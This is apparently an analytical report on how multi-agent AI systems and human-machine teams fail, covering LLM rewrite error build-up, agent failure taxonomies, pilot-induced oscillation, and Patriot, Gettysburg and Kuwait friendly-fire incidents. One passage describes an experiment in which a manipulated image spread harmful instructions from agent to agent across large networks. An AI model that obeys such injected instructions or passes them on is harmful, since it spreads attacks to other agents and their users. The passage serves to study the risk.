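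- private information
- network effects
- pressures in training and selection that favour bad behaviour
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops
- difficulties of commitment and trust
- goals or abilities that appear only in the group
- security weaknesses

The systems' goals explain little about the cases above. The developers of Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT agreed completely about what should happen to the references, but a bug put their bots in conflict. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that agents' incompetence or vulnerability can matter more than their objectives. They also note that mathematical models of learning agents often become chaotic, but in early 2025 they knew of no such behaviour in the most advanced AI systems.

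Researchers measured how errors build up when a language model repeatedly rewrites a text. They took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. An older model, GPT-3.5, then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as for teenagers or in a humorous tone, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. It answered about 96% correctly at the start and under 60% after the eighth rewrite. If the rate of loss was constant, each rewrite reduced the number of correct answers by only about 6%, which a reader comparing two consecutive versions could easily miss.

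The results overstate the danger in one respect, because a wrong answer doesn't show that the article had become false. A humorous version for teenagers may just leave out a date. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by 2025, and a newer one might lose less information. But a missing fact can do as much harm as a false one if the next agent needs it, for example when a summary of an intelligence report drops the word "unconfirmed".

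Errors can also spread through a network when someone plants them. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions from agent to agent during routine exchanges. In networks of up to a million agents, the number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only logarithmically with network size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, for instance, reaching a thousand agents takes about ten steps and reaching a million takes about twenty.

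The largest collection of data on ordinary failures is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It contains more than 1,600 traces, which are step-by-step records of agents at work, from seven popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. The paper's failure categories come from a close analysis of 150 of these traces. Human experts agreed well on how to classify them, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

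The result was 14 types of failure in three classes. Some come from the system's design, such as when an agent departs from its assigned role or nobody has specified when the work should stop. Others arise between agents, such as when one ignores another's input. The rest are checking failures, in which the team accepts a wrong result or doesn't examine it properly. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled the full set of traces, so the experts' score of 0.88 doesn't measure the accuracy of those labels.

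Cemri and colleagues doubt that better models alone will solve the problem. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compare agent teams to organisations, which can fail catastrophically if they are badly structured, even when their members are capable. Better models plausibly wouldn't fix a missing stopping rule, but they should reduce some of the other failures, such as ignoring another agent's message. The traces come from models that are now at least a year old, so we can't tell from them how much of the problem remains.

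How a team of agents is organised seems to affect how it fails. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents had to estimate probabilities for a market. In a pipeline, where each agent built on the previous one's work, the later agents didn't check whether the early evidence had any substance and produced a confident number anyway. In a team whose agents criticised each other's answers, the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. A team that had to reach consensus drifted towards the midpoint of its members' estimates.

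The three cases suggest that a team's structure gives some warning of its likely errors, though they can't show how often each arrangement fails. The paper considers such predictions feasible within the limits of its experiment. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) holds that safety tests of single agents can't predict cascading failures or collusion. The two claims are compatible, since a test of one agent doesn't show who will read its output. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that interaction creates new failures and changes how common the familiar ones are, so an error rate that is accurate for an agent alone may be wrong for the same agent in a team.

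Designers can't always rely on knowing the structure either. Some systems learn which agents should communicate with each other, and *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) reports that they can settle into different networks depending on their training data and chance. Its experiments therefore repeat training and testing three times for each setting. A developer who examined only one of these networks might miss a connection that causes trouble in another.

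One proposed remedy is to give several agents the same task and compare their answers. *The Six Sigma Agent* takes this approach, relying on redundancy and consensus instead of better individual agents. But copies of one model would make the same mistakes, as identical sensors do, and Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models. As the market case suggests, agents that discuss their answers before voting may also persuade the only correct one to change its answer, so it is safer to collect their answers separately.

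Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy also covers only teams with a common organiser and workspace, whereas allied forces may each bring agents that answer to their own commanders and keep their own secrets. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the two situations. Some failures, such as the loss of a shared conversation history, disappear when agents keep separate records. Others appear only when agents serve different sides, and some acts are loyal to one side but count as failures to the other. For example, an agent that withholds its own force's position from an ally's planning agent may be following orders while making the joint plan unsafe.

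### What carries over to weapons

Speed is the feature of the E-mini's fall that applies most directly to other systems. The E-mini lost more than 1% in half a second, too fast for any supervisor to notice and stop it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, expect something similar when military agents delegate tasks to each other, because delegation raises the pace of activity and leaves less time between a failure and its consequences. They cite Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026. Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. People still choose among the options, but the agents may have passed an error along several times before a person sees it.

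Trading volume linked the fund's program to the fast traders' programs, though nobody had connected them. The number of radar signals in an area could link military systems in the same way, if one system treats that number as a sign of attack and another responds to alerts by switching on more radars. Military systems could also come into conflict as RussBot and Cydebot did. If one of two air-defence units receives a new list of friendly aircraft and the other doesn't, each may treat the other's reports as errors and correct them.

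Most of the means of recovery available in markets and on Wikipedia are unavailable in combat. Every E-mini trade went through one exchange, which could stop them all at once, but no comparable body can stop the weapons of opposing forces. A force can build pauses into its own weapons but not into the enemy's. The loss of an aircraft to a missile also can't be reversed, as some trades and edits can. The exchange may cancel E-mini trades at prices outside what IFM calls the "no-bust range", and Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so editors could restore whatever Cyberbot II had deleted.

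Investigators of military incidents will also have less evidence. Kirilenko and colleagues had complete transaction records for the day of the crash and for three ordinary days, and Geiger and Halfaker could look up what each bot's developer had intended. After a clash between two countries' machines, each side will probably have only its own logs and little chance of learning what rules the other side's machines were following.

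## How can a human operator make a sound machine unstable?

A person operating a machine forms a feedback loop with it, because each reacts to the other. The best evidence comes from aviation, where test aircraft record both the pilot's movements and their own.

In January 1960, a T-38 jet trainer began to pitch slightly up and down while its pilot was applying no force to the stick. An automatic system meant to steady the aircraft was causing the motion. The pilot switched the system off and tried to stop the pitching by hand. Within about one cycle, the swings grew to 5 g in each direction, and they then reached 8 g, close to the airframe's limit. They stopped when he let go of the stick. *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a National Research Council study for NASA of unstable interactions between pilots and aircraft, describes the case.

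Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. The National Research Council preferred "pilot-involved" because it traced most severe cases to the aircraft's design. In its view, pilots in these cases usually made the oscillation worse because the aircraft's response misled them.

### The crossover model

Suppose a pilot is trying to keep the wings level in gusty air. She sees the aircraft bank, moves the stick, sees the result and corrects again. The engineer Duane McRuer found a regularity in how people do this, which his firm, STI (2007), calls McRuer's law. Pilots adjust their own behaviour to suit the aircraft, so that pilot and aircraft together respond in much the same way whichever aircraft it is. Near one critical frequency, the combination behaves approximately like

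ω·e^(−τs)/s.

Here ω is how aggressively the pilot corrects, τ is the total delay in pilot and machine, and s stands for rate of change. Dividing by s means that corrections build up over time, and e^(−τs) delays them by τ seconds. The bank angle therefore shrinks at a rate of ω times its value τ seconds earlier. With ω = 3 radians a second and no delay, a 10° bank would start to shrink at 30° a second.

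The critical frequency, or crossover frequency, is the frequency at which the loop gain equals one. In this model it is ω, so ω = 3 gives about one swing every two seconds.

The booksellers' prices exploded because the loop gain was above one and each rise caused another. A pilot's correction works against the error, so a high gain is useful as long as the correction arrives in time. If it arrives half a cycle late, the aircraft has already swung to the other side and the correction pushes it further. Half a cycle is 180°. The gradual build-up of corrections uses 90° of that, and the delay uses another ωτ radians, at 57.3° per radian. The remainder is the stability margin:

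margin = 90° − ωτ (in degrees).

With ω = 3 and τ = 0.3 seconds, the delay uses about 52° and leaves a margin of 38°. The wobble after a gust then shrinks to about a seventh of its size with each swing. If new control software adds another 0.25 seconds, the delay uses about 95° and the margin falls to about −5°. The pilot's corrections then amplify the oscillation, although the aircraft could still fly steadily if nobody touched the stick. Each swing is about 15% larger than the last, so the swings double in size in about 11 seconds.

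Correcting less strongly would help. At ω = 2, the margin is back to 27°, even with the longer delay. Letting go of the stick takes the pilot out of the loop, as it did in the T-38. But a pilot just above a runway may be unable to let go, and the National Research Council notes that stress tends to make pilots correct more strongly.

In one trial, a helicopter pilot had to hover beside a board mounted on a moving vehicle. With the helicopter's normal delay of 0.09 seconds, it wobbled somewhat but showed no tendency toward sustained oscillation. When engineers added 0.1 seconds of delay, a clear tendency appeared, and the pilot's rating of the aircraft worsened from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The National Research Council cautions that the delay may not have been the main cause, because the helicopter's motion can also shake the pilot's arm and so move the stick.

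The formula covers only the part of the pilot's output that follows from the error in a regular way. Engineers call the rest the remnant. In ordinary tracking the remnant is largely random, so a pilot who meets the same gust twice moves the stick slightly differently each time. Stapleford, McRuer and Magdaleno describe the human pilot as generally non-linear and changeable over time in *Pilot Describing Function Measurements in a Multiloop Task*, so the formula only approximates the pilot's behavior and can't predict the next movement of the stick.

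The remnant causes small wobbles that die away when the margin is positive, but when the margin is negative, one wobble can start a growing oscillation even without a gust. The remnant matters less once the oscillation is under way. According to the National Research Council, it then consists of faster ripples on top of the pilot's regular strokes, and these mostly fade as they pass around the loop. A severe oscillation can therefore be quite regular even though its start was hard to predict.

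### Why gentle tests can miss the fault

Pilots steer an aircraft by moving hinged surfaces on the wings and tail, and each surface has a maximum speed. Suppose that maximum is 40° a second, and the pilot swings the stick back and forth once every two seconds. If the stick commands 10° each way, the surface needs to reach only about 31° a second, so it keeps up. If the stick commands 30° each way, the surface would need to reach 94° a second. It can't, so it moves constantly at its top speed, travels only 20° each way, and turns back about 0.27 seconds after the stick does.

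That delay is slightly longer than the extra delay that destabilised the pilot in the earlier example, but a tester who kept every movement to 10° would not detect it. A pilot who sees a late response may also move the stick further, which lengthens the delay. If she calls for 40° each way, the delay grows to 0.33 seconds.

In some older aircraft, the stick became stiff when the control surfaces could not keep up with it. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, where only electrical signals connect the stick to the surfaces, the pilot may get no warning. The National Research Council found that surfaces were moving at their speed limit in almost all the severe oscillations it analysed. It was less clear whether the limit starts these oscillations or only worsens them, and the Council considered the process poorly understood.

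Engineers testing a backup control system for the F-14 fighter knew about this danger, because the system cut the top speed of the tail surfaces from 35° to 10° a second. They therefore checked the handling at each step of the approach to a tanker aircraft. It was excellent to within about five feet of the basket, the funnel at the end of the tanker's fuel hose. On contact, the F-14 pitched so violently that, by the time its fuel probe came free, it was above the tanker's tail and banked at 90°.

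Recordings from a later test with a similar result showed a change in the pilot's flying that the steps had not revealed. He had been holding formation on the tanker's fuselage, but for the last two or three feet he aimed at the basket instead. That required precision to within inches rather than feet, and his stick movements tripled in size.

Uneven stick sensitivity can cause the same kind of surprise. In almost all fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick's sensitivity varies with how far it is moved, and is usually lowest near the centre for fine control. Pilots in demanding tasks typically work at about two-thirds of the gain that would make the loop unstable, so a 50% rise is enough to start an oscillation. In an example from the National Research Council, the stick is three times as sensitive in the outer part of its range as in the inner part. Moving it one unit, to the edge of the inner part,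 produces one unit of response, and moving it another third of a unit produces a second. The response per unit of movement, averaged over the whole movement, is then 50% higher than at the centre.

### The YF-22 and the Gripen

On 25 April 1992, a YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, was making low passes over a runway at Edwards Air Force Base for photographers. At the end of the second pass the pilot selected afterburner and raised the landing gear. The aircraft began to pitch up and down at about 40 feet, and after four or five swings it hit the runway. The pilot escaped unhurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

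He first thought something had broken, but investigators found no malfunction. Raising the gear had automatically changed the stick's sensitivity. The engine nozzles were also set to swivel and help pitch the aircraft, and this combination made the stick far more sensitive near the ground than its designers intended. They had tuned the nozzle controls for manoeuvres at high altitude, and the test rules required the crew to switch the swivelling off at low level, but the test team had not followed this rule. Small stick movements now moved the tail surfaces at almost their maximum speed of 60° a second. Dornheim (1992) reported in the *Aviation Week* article *Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash* that Air Force investigators considered this condition very prone to pilot-induced oscillation.

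The crossover model shows why a sudden change in sensitivity is dangerous even without extra delay. Suppose a pilot has settled at ω = 3 with a delay of 0.3 seconds, and the aircraft suddenly responds twice as strongly to the same movement. Until she adjusts, ω is 6 and the margin is about −13°. The review team tried and failed to recreate the YF-22 oscillation with pilots in a simulator.

Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen fighter depends even more on its control system, because its designers made it unstable below the speed of sound to improve its performance. Its lift acts slightly ahead of its centre of gravity, so a computer must keep adjusting the control surfaces to stop the nose from rising or dropping. Without these adjustments, the aircraft can become uncontrollable within about a second, according to *JAS-kommissionens rapport om Gripen-projektet* (1994), the Swedish air force magazine FV-nytt's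 account of a parliamentary inquiry. The pilot's commands move the same surfaces, and if those commands already require the surfaces to move at their maximum speed, the computer can't make the further adjustments needed to keep the aircraft stable.

The first Gripen prototype crashed while landing in February 1989. The chief investigator saw no sign of pilot error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prototype Jet's Crash Renews Debate on Sweden Funding Costly Project*. The same pilot was flying another Gripen when it crashed during a display over central Stockholm on 8 August 1993. By then he had flown about 50 displays in Gripens.

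*Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK), describes the sequence. Coming out of a slow left turn, the pilot briefly pushed the stick fully right to level the wings. He reversed it after about 20° of roll, but the aircraft still rolled some 20° past level. The nose then rose unexpectedly, and he pushed the stick forward. After two swings in roll and pitch he pulled it back, the nose rose sharply at low speed, and he ejected. About 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most fairly minor, although one woman spent about three weeks in hospital with burns.

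Engineers quoted by the National Research Council calculated that the delay between stick and pitch response had grown from under 0.1 seconds to about 0.8 seconds. If the pilot's own reactions added 0.2 seconds, then under the crossover model he would have had to keep ω below about 1.6, roughly half the value in the earlier example. But the model doesn't explain the end of the flight, because the aircraft finally pitched up instead of continuing to oscillate.

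SHK attributed both crashes to deficiencies in the control system, and the parliamentary inquiry added that the deficiencies differed between the two. Between the crashes, Sweden's defence procurement agency had reported that the original faults were fixed and that the system had been reliable. But a reliable system could still have a fault that appeared only when the pilot made unusually large and rapid commands. The inquiry also found signs that the project had given the human's role relatively little attention, and rather late.

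Almost every fly-by-wire aircraft in the National Research Council's survey had at least one such event during development. The Council received few reports of such events from aircraft in service, but it could not tell whether developers had found all the faults or whether nobody was recording the incidents. Reporting was voluntary, in-service recorders captured less detail, and airline pilots often blamed their own flying.

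The problem also occurred after the YF-22, in an F/A-22 that flew through another fighter's wake. The aircraft began a growing pitch oscillation, with its tail surfaces moving at their maximum rate, according to FlightGlobal's *Wake turbulence led to overstressing and $3.6 million-worth of damage to airframe*. The U.S. Air Force's *Report flight control deficiency causes Raptor damage* states that the investigating board named a deficiency in the flight control system as the primary cause.

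### Operators who adapt

Pilots usually learn to avoid mild oscillations. Of 15 oscillation incidents during tests of the Saab J-35 fighter in 1960, seven happened to pilots who were flying it for the first time. But the National Research Council warns that test pilots adapt very quickly and may compensate for a flaw without noticing it.

The first five pilots to test the Boeing 777 had no difficulty landing it. On the thirty-fifth landing, in July 1994, the speedbrakes opened automatically after touchdown and the nose dropped. The pilot pulled back, the aircraft responded too strongly, and he pushed forward. The cycle repeated twice more before the other pilot stepped in and the nose wheel touched the runway.

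Boeing's simulator had the same flaw, but pilots using it only found that they worked harder and flew less accurately. A simulated landing lacks the urgency of a real one. Engineers reproduced the problem in a real aircraft by asking pilots to hold an exact nose angle while rolling along the runway. They then reduced one of the software's gains at touchdown from 8 to 3.

A flight test therefore measures an aircraft together with a particular pilot at one stage of learning. The pilot who flies it in service may have different habits, and those habits can persist after the aircraft has changed. Automation makes this more likely if it hides the change. In October 1994, ice is thought to have weakened the roll control of an ATR 72 airliner near Roselawn in the United States while the autopilot compensated. When the autopilot disconnected, the crew suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose deterioration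 they had not felt, and they never regained stable flight.

### Conflicting loops

A person and a machine can also work against each other when the machine is set to do something the person does not intend. In April 1994, the pilot of a China Airlines Airbus approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally activated the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew then engaged the autopilots, perhaps expecting them to return to the approach path. The autopilots instead adjusted the tail for a climb while the pilot pushed the nose down to continue the landing, and this conflict produced no oscillation to warn the crew. By the time the pilot disconnected the autopilots and tried to climb, the tail setting was so extreme that the nose rose to 52.6° and the aircraft stalled at 1,800 feet.

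During low flight over hilly ground, a Tornado pilot misinterpreted two actions of the autopilot, switched it off and tried to counteract them. The control system gave pitch priority over roll, so his roll commands did not reach the tail, and he became trapped in a loop, struggling to control the aircraft in both pitch and roll. He got out of it only when he started searching the control panel for a switch.

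In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) apply the idea to decisions. They draw the operator's cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting beside the machine's cycle, which may run at a very different speed. They then mark each point where information passes between the two and list what could go wrong there.

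In one invented example, software advises air traffic controllers on where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. Small changes in the data may keep reordering the queue, or the advice may take too long to understand. After enough bad experiences, controllers may ignore the software even when it is right, or follow it without understanding it, which is close to automation bias. Pilots who don't always follow collision-avoidance instructions pose a related problem for designers.

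Controllers could also learn to wait until the recommended order settles. But the aircraft keep moving while they wait, which changes the data and may reorder the queue again. A trial with newcomers who act on the first recommendation would not produce this loop. Larwood and colleagues discuss hysteresis, a built-in resistance to switching, as one remedy. The software could, for instance, keep the current order unless a new one would save at least two minutes. Their paper presents a method of analysis but no measurements, so it can't show how common such failures are or how many the method would catch.

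### Where the crossover model stops

The crossover model describes continuous tracking, in which a person sees an error, corrects it and sees the result moments later. Even most flying does not fit this description, because pilots mainly make practised, separate movements, as the National Research Council points out, and few tasks need constant correction. The model could reasonably apply to someone who steers a drone over a radio link or keeps a sight on a moving target. Extra delay in the link would then reduce the stability margin, just as it does in a cockpit.

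Someone who approves or refuses an attack makes a single decision and may have no chance to correct it. They are not tracking a continuous error, so ω and the stability margin don't apply. Delay still matters, because if the picture on the screen is five seconds old, a lorry travelling at 20 metres a second is 100 metres from where it appears.

Repeated decisions can still form a feedback loop, though a slower one than steering. A crew that has just fired at a false target may demand more evidence next time, miss a real target, and then demand too little. If the crew corrects too late and too much, it could keep alternating between firing at false targets and missing real ones, but a model of how people steer can't predict when that would happen.

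## What happened when crews and automated air defences interacted in combat, and was it avoidable?

Crews of US Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and other missiles, engaged eleven targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died.

A Patriot's computer sorts the objects on its radar into types, such as aircraft or ballistic missiles, and works in one of two modes. In semi-automatic mode it can't fire until an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

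### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait past a Patriot battery whose crew were watching for ballistic missiles. As the aircraft began to descend, a symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification signal, got no reply, and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defence.

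The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered many missile models from around the world, so they were broad enough to match an aircraft coming in to land. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The computer also used identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a coded signal, and counted a missing answer as one sign of a hostile missile. The crew's own IFF check added little, because the same missing answer had already contributed to the symbol on their screen. This is a common-cause error, in which two safeguards fail together because they rely on the same faulty information.

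The Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power, and the cockpit warnings did not show every such failure. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the flight, and the navigator had checked the switches in the air. Crews had procedures for returning without IFF, but could use them only if they knew it had failed.

Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted form of IFF, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. The codes would have helped only if the Tornado's unencrypted IFF still worked, and a loss of power could have disabled both forms.

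Neighbouring units might have corrected the mistake, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery nearby. They had no wider picture of the air traffic around them. The planners of the Tornado's route had also not allowed for the Patriots' positions.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms.

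US Central Command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF failure, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Several of these factors, if corrected alone, could have changed the outcome. A working IFF would have prevented the shot, and narrower criteria or a short delay before firing probably would have too.

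### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports another incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response. The aircraft was an F-16, and nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, adds that the battery was believed to be an enemy one. The board's full report is classified, and the public summary does not say how the battery had classified the F-16, whether IFF had failed, or how long the pilot had to decide.

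Even so, the incident had most of the elements of a feedback loop. When a battery's radar follows an aircraft, the pilot has a reason to attack the radar, and the attack gives the battery's crew a reason to treat nearby aircraft as hostile. Each response would seem to confirm the other side's mistaken belief that it faces an enemy.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the F/A-18 was lost after commanders had tried to make the system safer. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led a study of the 2003 shootdowns. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

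Then the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare them, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

Under the standby setting, with the computers in automatic mode, the familiar order "ready" now amounted to "fire". An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls the board's judgement hindsight bias and thinks the crews did what their training and commanders had encouraged.

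Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference but does not identify the source, which may have been neighbouring radars. Ten years earlier, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) had said that the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because better IFF might save a misclassified aircraft, but a phantom target can't answer an IFF signal.

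After this second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, forbade their crews to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so the rule was never tested against one.

### Few enemies and many friends

The Defense Science Board compared the nine ballistic missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. The batteries wrongly engaged two aircraft, only about one for every 20,000 flights. But because enemy missiles were so rare, friendly aircraft made up 18% of the targets engaged. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%.

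The board considered Patriot's operating methods a poor match for the war in Iraq. The largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, in which hesitation is dangerous and most fast objects are hostile. In Iraq, about 60 batteries had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure would probably happen somewhere.

The board recommended more operator control, but it also judged the missile defence "a substantial success", because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Giving operators more time to check the computer's output could have led to deaths on the ground. Better identification and tracking information would reduce this conflict, and the board found serious gaps in both. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. The different air-defence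 systems also could not reliably share and match their radar tracks, which left some batteries working almost alone.

Hawley traces the problem further back, to Safeguard, a system the United States built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, but Patriot worked lower down, among ordinary aircraft. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on the automatic mode while reducing crews' training and experience.

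Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. But Hawley found that software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem, and that warnings about it had not reached crew training. Crews practised fixed drills, and personnel rules often put inexperienced people in key positions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an earlier Army briefing, which similarly concluded that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills needed to track aircraft "atrophy".

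General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts anyone can do this reliably. He thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever authority the crew formally have.

The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported, without giving a rate, that similar incidents still happened in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Those tests are some of the best evidence that the 2003 errors were more than bad luck.

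### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, twenty-one years after the Patriot cases, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired on aircraft from its own carrier group. The cruiser was responsible for the group's air defence in the Red Sea, and the group had just begun strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for Houthi anti-ship missiles.

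They fired one missile at each of two F/A-18s. The first missile destroyed its target after both crew members had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. They also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it. The Navy published a heavily redacted, 152-page investigation a year later. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) is one of several detailed accounts of its findings.

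TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the clearest account of the technical failures. The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed intermittently in several ways. Link 16, the radio network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also been unreliable and had been down for about three hours earlier that night. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the ship fired. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

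A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships besides Gettysburg, and that the Navy had found several software faults in Aegis, the automated combat system on its warships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting them. The Tornado's IFF fault affected only that aircraft, but a fault in a ship's IFF can stop the ship from recognising any friendly aircraft. That may be why three jets came under suspicion in such a short time.

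The people on watch did not know the IFF was faulty. They believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and they had marked the two F/A-18s as "unknown" instead of "friendly". A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the officer supervising the watch took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire.

That five-minute delay probably made little difference to the second missile, because the crew launched both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., according to the investigators' timeline. Anyone who wanted to stop the second one had about a minute, roughly as long as the Patriot crew had in 2003. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators nevertheless concluded the admiral in charge of the group should have stepped in. The delay did matter for the third aircraft, which was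 safe only because nobody fired.

The organisational causes began weeks earlier. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose aircraft it had to recognise. Its crew took no part in planning that day's strikes, and the group's air defence plan did not reach every unit. One official complained that a joint exercise had lasted only two days, which left no time to find out what went wrong and try something else. Reports of the failing equipment were not passed properly up the chain of command.

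The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives the most weight to a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not speak up firmly enough against a mistake. The summary does not mention IFF or Link 16, although the investigation covered both.

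The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that crew members had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

The investigators also said that the captain had lost awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Information held elsewhere in the group could help him only if someone passed it on in time. The Navy relieved the captain a few weeks after the shootdown, but the fleet commander also took some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group.

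The published accounts treat both shots as the captain's decision. Automation contributed a false picture of the sky, and a person acted on it.

### Kuwait, March 2026

The war with Iran has produced another serious case, though much less is known about it. On 2 March 2026, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged that its forces had shot the jets down by mistake, according to the Associated Press's *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026). Iranian state television claimed that Iran had targeted one of them.

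Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said it was investigating the cause. Antena 3's Romanian report, *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), relays a Wall Street Journal account in which unnamed sources said that Kuwaiti forces had declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar, and that one Kuwaiti pilot in an F/A-18 then fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Central Command declined to comment. The two accounts may not conflict, since "air defenses" suggests a missile battery on the ground but can also include fighters.

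*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in September that Congressional Research Service data list the three jets as friendly-fire losses. This supports the general explanation, but who fired and why the Kuwaitis mistook the jets for enemies remain unconfirmed.

If the newspaper's sources are right, a pilot selected the targets and no autonomous weapon was involved. Software could have helped to produce the "hostile" label that misled the pilot, but it is unclear from the reports how Kuwaiti forces arrived at it, so the case can't count as evidence about autonomy. It suggests that a wrong label, once shared, can lead to the loss of several aircraft even when a person fires every missile.

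### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Charles Perrow, who coined the term "normal accident", argued in 1984 that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. This is likely when the parts can affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor see, and tight coupling leaves so little slack or delay that a fault spreads before anyone can step in.

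Perrow thought that such systems need two incompatible kinds of management. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when unexpected faults occur, but tight coupling requires strict rules and central control. The Patriot force tried both within weeks. The isolated crew was free to fire at the Tornado but lacked the information to decide well. The later Air Force rule moved decisions to people with more information, but they would often have had too little time to decide.

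High-reliability theorists reply that some organisations do hazardous work for years with very few accidents. Researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants in the 1980s. They attributed the low accident rates to constant practice, close attention to small errors, people who check each other's work, and leaders who let the person with the most relevant knowledge decide.

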